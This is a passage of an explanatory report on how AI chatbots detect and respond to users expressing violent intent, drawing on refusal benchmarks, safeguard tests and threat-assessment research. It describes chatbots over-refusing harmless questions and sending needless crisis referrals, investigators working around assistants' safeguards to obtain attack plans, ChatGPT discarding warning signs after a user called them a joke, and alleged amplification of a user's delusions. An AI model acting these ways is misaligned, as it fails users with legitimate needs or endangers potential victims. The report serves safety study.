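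In a different kind of test, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office worked around the safeguards of four leading assistants and got feasible attack plans from all of them, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

### Danger that emerges over time

OpenAI has tested whether ChatGPT detects danger that is not apparent from any single message. For its May 2026 announcement, it wrote difficult conversations in which something the user said earlier changed the meaning of a later request. It then measured how often the model gave the intended safe response before and after a set of updates, including the safety summaries that carry warnings from one chat to another.

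| Type of risk | Improvement within one long chat | Improvement across several chats |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |

The announcement doesn't give the pass rates before or after the updates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to 91%. But the figure does imply that, before the updates, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the tests in which the warning about harm to others came in an earlier chat. If 52% is a relative increase, the earlier pass rate was at most 66%, because otherwise the new rate would exceed 100%. If it means 52 percentage points, the earlier pass rate was at most 48%.

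The improvement within long chats may have been small because ChatGPT already handled most of those cases well, or because those cases were difficult to improve.

OpenAI also did not publish a false-alarm rate. It reported that responses in everyday chats remained "broadly comparable", and that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. But most everyday chats have nothing to do with violence. If one chat in 1,000 came from a crime novelist or someone similar, the updates could spoil all of those chats without noticeably changing the average. A better check would test harmless people whose earlier messages sound dangerous.

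The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some presumably contained mistakes, which could lead ChatGPT to respond more cautiously to a user because of something the user never said.

Systems that look for patterns over time may also miss a danger that someone states openly in their first chat. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes tests of OpenAI's alerts to parents, which cover suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and violent activity. On more than a dozen new teen accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Accounts with weeks of conversations about mental health produced four alerts in total. OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer.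 The tests did not cover threats to other people, so alerts about violence may work differently.

### The same request with different reasons

The clearest way to measure the effect of stated intent is to send a model the same request several times and change only the reason given for it. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the stated reason.

Tech Against Terrorism tested models with three versions of each request. The user stated a harmful purpose in one, gave no harmful purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the results, reports that models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% when it was research.

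The effect may be larger for models with working safeguards. Two of the 27 models had none and complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the overall figures include these two, and they complied equally often whatever reason was given, the other 25 models complied with about 11% of the harmful versions and 38% of the research versions.

An admission of harmful intent can make models comply less often, and a claim to be a researcher can make them comply more often, so the gap between 17% and 42% combines both effects. Separating them requires the compliance rate for the version with no stated purpose. If that rate were 40%, nearly the whole gap would come from the admission, whereas if it were 19%, the gap would come mostly from the claim to be a researcher.

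*Guardrails Under Test* treats the gap as a structural weakness in how developers build safeguards. That criticism is fair for help with mass-casualty weapons, but not for moderately useful answers, where a stated purpose can rightly change the decision. The testers counted every compliant answer as help for a terrorist, even when the user claimed to be a researcher, so a model can score perfectly only by refusing honest researchers too.

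Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a similar experiment with much milder requests. They wrote 45 neutral questions and gave each a harmless and a harmful reason. For example, a user asks for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to adapt them to offend people. They sent the questions to nine models from early 2025 or earlier, with each reason and with no reason. They did the same with 440 questions that look harmful but can have an innocent explanation.

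The models often answered the neutral questions when the reason was harmless and refused in various ways when it was harmful. They refused the alarming questions more often to begin with, but the reason still affected their responses. So both the wording of a request and its purpose seem to matter, and an innocent explanation may not fully make up for alarming words.

Training may be partly responsible. Developers often train chatbots with *reward models*, which score possible answers so that the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring ones. When Zheng and colleagues gave several reward models the neutral questions, most gave higher scores to full or partial answers when the reason for asking was harmless and to refusals when it was harmful.

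Other facts about the user can also affect whether a model refuses. In 2024, Victoria Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, the same requests with different invented user biographies. It was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from users described as young, female or Asian American. Even the user's favourite sports team affected refusals. Threat assessors have found no demographic profile of an attacker, so differences like these add errors without improving safety.

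Tech Against Terrorism sent all its questions in English, but models could be more or less cautious in other languages. A harmless English idiom could also sound like a threat when a user translates it literally.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Researchers began measuring over-refusal systematically when early chatbots refused harmless questions because of a single alarming word. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. One of the safe questions is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to answer. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright.

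OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is far larger, with about 80,000 harmless requests that sound risky. The researchers used AI models to create these by rewriting harmful requests, and used other models to check that the results were safe. They also picked out about 1,000 especially difficult questions, and added 600 harmful requests so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

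Some small models still have this problem. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), four models trained to be safer answered between 71% and 83% of XSTest's safe questions. One refused every request in a standard set of harmful ones but answered only 72% of the safe questions. Another answered 83% of the safe questions but complied with 5% of the harmful requests. Large commercial assistants, which are trained on far more examples, may do much better.

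Common Sense Media measured both kinds of mistake in one commercial product. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health messages called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. After OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, the chatbot offered some resource in 74% of those 201 cases.

The psychiatrists thought that none of the 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them, or 90%. It was more likely to offer a resource to a teenager asking about ADHD than to one who needed it. The ADHD messages were only one group, so 90% isn't ChatGPT's overall false-alarm rate. An unnecessary phone number does a teenager much less harm than a refusal would, but Common Sense Media points out that teenagers who keep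 seeing unneeded referrals may stop reading them.

ChatGPT also seemed to accept one tester's claim to be joking. The tester, using a 13-year-old's account, described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then said it was a joke and asked the chatbot to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. If it treated violent statements the same way, any user could get it to disregard a warning sign by saying they were joking.

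### Who gets refused by mistake

A short test question about a Python process can show that a model makes a mistake, but not whom the mistake harms. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studies people who use chatbots for mental health support. One participant was discussing how alcohol affects people differently as they age, and the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice and told the person to see a doctor. Participants felt especially invalidated when a chatbot wrongly treated them as risky or malicious. Mental health professionals in the study said that a chatbot that refuses a request can overlook the need behind it, such as when someone asks where to find methamphetamine.

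People venting about a boss or a former partner are also likely to be refused. They may ask for nothing dangerous, in which case a refusal protects nobody and ends a conversation that might have calmed them down. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a test of 11 chatbots that takes a different approach to such users. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against online extremism, wrote conversations in which users either seek information or express a grievance. In the grievance conversations, a chatbot passes if it avoids pushing the user towards an extreme ideology, so it can do well by responding helpfully to the user's anger.

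In fiction, the violent intent belongs to a character. But if a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a killer's first-person account of planning a murder and doesn't explain the passage, the message looks like someone describing a murder plan. Terrorism researchers and content moderators have to ask about attacks for their work. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, models did not comply with 58% of the requests from users who said they were researchers. Some of those requests were too dangerous to answer for anyone, but others may not have been.

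Mistaken refusals can harm victims of violence the most. A woman who asks how someone could secretly track her phone may be trying to escape a stalker, but a stalker could ask the same question. If she also writes that she wants to kill the man following her, a model that refuses because of the threat could withhold information that would keep her safe.

Under the decision rule, a few such people can change whether the assistant should refuse. In the earlier example of a moderately useful answer, the benefit to a harmless user was one hour, and the assistant should refuse if more than about 0.1% of users meant harm. Suppose the answer helps one harmless user in 100 escape an attacker, a benefit worth 1,000 hours, and is worth one hour to the rest. The average benefit rises to about 11 hours and the threshold to about 1.1%, so a statement that raised the chance of harm to 0.2% would no longer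 justify refusing.

The best measurements of the downsides of refusal concern how people feel about it. Zheng and colleagues had 480 American participants play users with harmless or harmful motives and rate 3,840 responses. Flat refusals did the most to lower participants' satisfaction, their ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness and their willingness to use it again. Giving general information without practical detail reduced the negative reactions by more than half. The participants' assigned motives made almost no difference. But they were playing a part and did not need the answers, so their ratings can't show how often a refusal leaves a real person in danger or makes them give up looking for help.

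### Who decides the right answer

Every one of these tests depends on someone's judgement of how the model should have responded.

| Test | Who or what decides the right response | Harmless requests included? |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | The campaign group and its partners | None reported |
| Tech Against Terrorism | The group's own graders | No, it treats every request as harmful |
| OpenAI's long conversations | The company | Only in a separate check of everyday chats |
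| XSTest | The researchers who wrote the questions | Yes |
| Common Sense Media's crisis messages | Three psychiatrists | Yes |
| Christchurch Call Foundation | A majority of human judges | Yes, some users are only venting or curious |

Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the Christchurch Call Foundation, told Jankowicz that both the people consulted on the test and the judges had different views of what counts as harm. The foundation therefore fails a chatbot on a conversation if most judges do. A narrow majority counts the same as a unanimous vote, though it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot did something wrong.

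Using an AI model as the judge is faster but does not remove the problem. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against the rules that AI companies had published for them. When each company's own model acted as judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74% and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64%. All three models are now old. Gemini was generally a lenient judge and GPT-4.1 a harsher one, so part of the difference between companies may come from the judging. Ahmed and colleagues also found that ambiguous wording in a rule could lead judges to fail answers that followed its spirit, and they acknowledge that their task has no objective standard of accuracy.

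A model could follow a company's rules perfectly and still be unable to predict violence. A tester applying Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules would give a model full marks for refusing everyone who says they want to sharpen a knife to stab a housemate, even if nearly all of them were harmless. The testers invented their users, so there is no later behaviour to check the model's judgement against.

The invented users may also make danger easier to spot than it usually is. To test whether a model detects harmful intent, testers have to put some sign of it in the conversation. A model that does well with openly violent test users could still help a careful planner who gives no reason for the request.

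Tests can reveal some failures without data on what users do later. For example, a model fails if it gives detailed instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, because these are too dangerous to give to anyone. The lack of this data matters far more for requests of intermediate risk, where the right decision depends on how many senders mean harm.

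## What do refusing, asking questions, ending the chat and banning each achieve?

Most tests of chatbots measure whether the model withheld help. But a user who wants to stab his housemate still lives with him after a refusal. The wording of the assistant's reply and what the company does next may affect the housemate's safety more than whether the user learns to sharpen a knife.

### Refusing

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models refused 77% of all requests and 95% of those about violent crime. About 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as that the act was harmful or illegal, while 23% gave no reason and 6% cited the model's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 their successors apologised in 4% or fewer. The lack of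 an apology may not matter much when someone asks how to hurt a person, since a clear refusal is appropriate.

Li and colleagues were more critical of some of the models' expressions of concern. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. They argue that such replies treat the user as mentally ill or immoral, which may provoke people to argue with the refusal. The user had not mentioned wanting to hurt anyone, so a thriller writer asking the same question could have received the same advice.

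Suggesting professional help is more reasonable when the user has said he wants to stab his housemate. Even then, most angry people are not ill, and asking what happened with the housemate shows concern without implying a diagnosis. Li and colleagues didn't measure how users reacted, so the claim that this wording provokes people is still untested.

In 39% of refusals, the model gave the user some safer help instead. It did so least often for violent and sexual requests, yet a user in a violent argument may badly need other help, such as finding somewhere else to sleep that night.

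### Asking and talking

Threat assessors ask questions partly to judge danger and partly to reduce it. *Threat Assessment in Schools* (Fein, Vossekuil and colleagues, 2002) describes the Secret Service's approach for schools, in which an assessor tries to learn what the student's grievance is, whether anyone has tried to resolve it, and whether the student sees any alternative to violence. The assessor also looks for evidence of a plan, access to weapons, and despair, and for an adult the student trusts.

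They recommend asking the student directly about his intentions, in a neutral tone, because adolescents often answer honestly. The interview may also help a student who has mixed feelings about attacking, by showing him that someone cares what happens to him. But they warn against relying too heavily on the student's account and advise checking it against other evidence.

The best test of this approach is a randomised trial of the Virginia threat assessment guidelines, which Dewey Cornell helped to develop. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes the trial's design and results. One Virginia school district randomly chose 20 of its 40 schools to receive training immediately, while the other 20 waited a year. During that year, staff identified 201 students who had made threats, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the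 others.

| What happened to the student | Trained schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Received counselling | 56% | 25% |
| School met with parents | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Moved to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

The training clearly changed how schools responded, but the trial couldn't show whether it prevented violence, because only seven students carried out their threats, too few to compare the groups. If 3.5% of students who make threats would normally carry them out and the guidelines halved that rate, a trial would need about 1,300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial does show that schools could keep many more of these students in class without a wave of attacks.

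Listening can also reveal a plan. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the National Threat Assessment Center examined 67 plots against American schools that were discovered before an attack. Friends and classmates noticed what the plotters said about their plans more often than anyone else did. Some of the plotters might never have attacked, so the number of lives saved is unknown. A user can tell a chatbot the same things they would tell a friend, but the chatbot can't tell a teacher unless the company has given it a way to.

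### Questions that screen and questions that help

The advice to ask directly seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule against asking about intent when deciding whether to refuse, but an assessor can check the answer.

Suppose a user says he wants to stab someone and asks how to sharpen a knife. If the assistant asks, "Do you really want to stab him?" and explains sharpening when the user says no, the question is a screening test that anyone can pass by lying. If the assistant withholds the advice whatever the user says and asks what happened between them, the user doesn't have that reason to lie, and talking about it may help.

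The answer to a helpful question can reveal danger. If the user replies that he is standing outside the housemate's bedroom, the assistant should urge him to leave the house and call someone at once. An assistant can therefore become more careful because of an answer without treating any answer as a reason to give the help it withheld. A novelist who forgot to mention her novel would miss out on help if the assistant never asked, but OpenAI's rule doesn't stop her from explaining unprompted.

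### Whether a chatbot can calm someone

There is little direct evidence on whether a chatbot can calm someone considering violence. Research on anger suggests that encouraging people to vent is a poor way to calm them. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Brad Bushman, students who hit a punching bag while thinking about someone who had angered them ended up angrier than students who sat quietly. Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman's 2024 review of 154 studies found that calming activities, such as breathing exercises, reduced anger, while activities that raised arousal generally did not. A chatbot that keeps asking about a grievance might therefore make the user angrier.

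Chatbots can sometimes change entrenched beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If the fired warehouse worker wrongly believes that his manager invented a complaint, patiently discussing the evidence with him might help. But the participants were study volunteers, and probably few of them were planning an attack.

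Chatbots may validate or amplify delusions in vulnerable people, according to a March 2026 review in The Lancet Psychiatry described in eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Researchers also warned that directly challenging a delusion can make the person withdraw further. If a man says his neighbour is poisoning him, the assistant could acknowledge his fear without agreeing that he is being poisoned, and encourage him to contact someone he trusts.

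### Ending the chat or banning the user

Ending a chat or closing an account stops the tool from helping, at least for a while, but the person may be just as dangerous afterwards. Threat assessors have long warned schools of a similar problem with expulsion. Fein and colleagues say that suspending or expelling a student can trigger violence, immediately or later, unless the school also provides support and keeps the situation under control. The student may decide he has nothing left to lose, and may have less supervision at home than at school. The Secret Service likewise concluded from its study of averted plots that removing a student doesn't eliminate the risk.

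Losing access to a chatbot is usually much less serious than losing a school place, although it could hurt someone who confides in nobody else. The two are more alike in the loss of supervision, because a company that bans a user can no longer see whether he is moving towards an attack. He may open another account without the company noticing, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or use a model on his own computer that nobody monitors.

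The case for a ban is strongest when the chatbot is making the user more dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit over a user who faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and helped him plan violence, and that this would continue if he regained access after his release. If these allegations are true, it would be hard to justify leaving his account open so that the company could monitor him.

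The earlier figures for the fired worker show how these two considerations compare. Suppose a chatbot that agrees with him raises his chance of attacking from 1% to 1.3%, and a ban returns it to 1%. Leaving the account open would then be better only if the company had more than a 23% chance of noticing his plan and getting someone to stop it. Given the backlog of disturbing chats that the Pulitzer Center described, the chance may well be lower. But if a better conversation reduced his chance of attacking to 0.7%, keeping the account open would be safer than a ban even if the company never noticed his plan. The company should therefore first try to change how the chatbot responds to him, unless he is using it to prepare an attack.

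Some restrictions seem to help, particularly those that keep a person away from the target. *A Multifactorial Model of Threat Assessment Activity Applied to Educational Settings* (Viñas-Racionero, 2018) examined 332 cases reported to a university's police department. Measures that contained the person's behaviour and limited contact with the target were associated with less problematic behaviour over time, but a chatbot ban doesn't keep anyone away from a target. The study also had no random assignment, and some people would probably have calmed down anyway, since police tend to hear about them at their worst.

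Ending a single chat is milder than a ban, because the user can return and the company can still see what he writes. It may also interrupt a conversation that is making him angrier. But if he was asking for help to control himself, it cuts off that help.

A company could also tell someone who knows the user. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user might need support. It didn't say whether this would cover threats to others. A contact could visit the user or take away a gun, but the company would have to check that the contact wasn't the person the user had threatened. A man who threatens his ex-girlfriend might well have named her as his contact before they separated.

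### Calling the police

Police can check on a possible victim in person, which neither a model nor a company reviewer can do. After the Florida man threatened his former girlfriend, officers went to check that she was safe, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). She told them that he had been jealous and controlling, that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction, and that he had kept contacting her since. Her account was strong evidence that the danger was not confined to his chats.

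The referral may still have come late. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that the man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill her by the end of the month. The county sheriff's office received the chats in May. If those dates are right, his deadline had passed before local police could act.

Therapists' reports to police give some idea of what referrals lead to. In San Francisco, 52% of the 337 patients in *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* were later involuntarily committed to psychiatric care. Of the 229 whose records the researchers examined more closely, 14% were later arrested, though not necessarily in connection with the threat. Mental health staff had usually met these patients, so a company that knows its users only from text may refer more harmless people.

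Referrals may also affect some groups more than others. African Americans were overrepresented among the San Francisco patients whom clinicians reported, compared with other patients in public care. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected bias or real differences in risk.

The more harm police do to innocent people, the more likely an attack must be to justify a referral. Suppose a referral would prevent 30% of the murders that referred users would otherwise commit, and a murder takes away 350,000 hours of life. Referring a would-be killer then saves 105,000 hours on average. If police questioning harms an innocent user as much as losing 200 hours, a referral is worthwhile when the chance of a murder is above about 0.2%. If questioning typically leads to a wrongful charge that does as much harm as losing 10,000 hours, the chance must be above about 9%. These figures are only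 illustrative.

The National Institute of Justice reports that in schools using the Virginia guidelines, only 5% of student threats led to criminal charges and 1% to an arrest. Staff can often resolve a threat without the police because they know the student and can call the student's parents, while an AI company normally doesn't know an adult user and can't call their parents.

### Whether people stop confiding

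The calculation above leaves out people who stop talking about violence because they fear a report. Therapists have argued about this since the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar had told a psychologist that he wanted to kill her. The psychologist had him detained, but he was soon released, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar dropped out of treatment and killed her months later. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens, and many states adopted similar rules.

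Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated a 5% rise in homicides by comparing each state's homicide rate before and after it adopted a mandatory duty-to-warn law. He adjusted for national trends and for local conditions such as unemployment and policing, as he explains in his dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). The laws had no apparent effect on other crimes, which makes it less likely that he was only measuring a general rise in crime.

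The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. Edwards cites a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by about half to raise total homicides by 5%, unless the laws also kept many dangerous people from seeking treatment. He also cites a survey in which 60% of therapists thought patients had become more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But he acknowledges that therapists had reason to exaggerate, because the laws increased their liability.

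Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim*, Binder and McNiel (1996) interviewed 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had issued a warning. Those who had done so said that in most cases the warning had little effect on therapy or improved it. Nearly three-quarters of the intended victims they reached already knew of the threat. But trainees may not notice when a patient becomes guarded, and interviews with them can't show how many people avoided therapy altogether.

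The clearest evidence of a deterrent effect concerns a different crime, child sexual abuse. In 1988, Maryland began requiring therapists to report adult patients who disclosed that they had sexually abused children during treatment. At one clinic, such disclosures fell from an average of 21 a year to zero, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*. The law may have deterred some abuse, but it is far more likely that patients stopped admitting to it.

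These findings may differ partly because people weren't equally certain of being reported. Maryland's patients could expect a report after any such disclosure, while therapists under the Tarasoff rule report only serious threats and may protect the victim in another way. OpenAI refers very few users to the police, so an angry person's chance of a police visit is tiny, but news coverage could make it seem much higher. Companies could reduce the fear of being reported by explaining what they do and don't report, although a careful attacker could use that explanation to avoid detection.

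How a professional makes a report may also matter. Carlson, Friedman and Riggert, in *The Duty to Warn/Protect*, describe cases in which warning a potential victim helped the therapy, especially when the patient took part in the process. A company could ask a user to contact a relative or a crisis service before his situation becomes serious enough for a referral. But telling him about a police report in advance would be reckless if he might attack before officers arrived.

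Warning the intended victim directly is another option, but it is often impossible. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* points out that violent language in chats often identifies no target. According to Lawfare, how the Tarasoff principle applies to AI companies is largely unresolved.

### How much evidence each response needs

A response needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm to an innocent user or be harder to undo. The standards in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, and no company has tested them as a set.

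| Response | What it can achieve | Main risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or leave out details | Denies practical help | Turns away someone with a good reason to ask | None about the user if the answer is too dangerous for anyone; otherwise, a sign of harmful intent and an answer that would be useful for it |
| Ask what has happened and discuss it | May calm the user or reveal urgent danger | May offend the user or feed the grievance | One violent statement that could be serious |
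| End the chat | Interrupts a harmful conversation | Cuts off someone seeking help | Repeated fixation on violence after attempts to change the subject or calm the user |
| Notify a trusted contact | Involves someone who can visit | Exposes private thoughts, or alerts the wrong person | Several signs of serious risk, the user's earlier consent, and no sign that the contact is the target |
| Ban the account | Stops the service from aiding or encouraging violence | Loses sight of the user, who may go elsewhere | A reviewer's finding that the user is planning violence with the service, or that it is making him more dangerous and a milder response has failed |
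| Refer to the police | Allows a search for weapons and protection for the target | Arrest or injury of a harmless person, and less candour from others | A reviewer's finding of a credible danger of serious violence soon, based on signs such as planning, preparation or harassment of the target |
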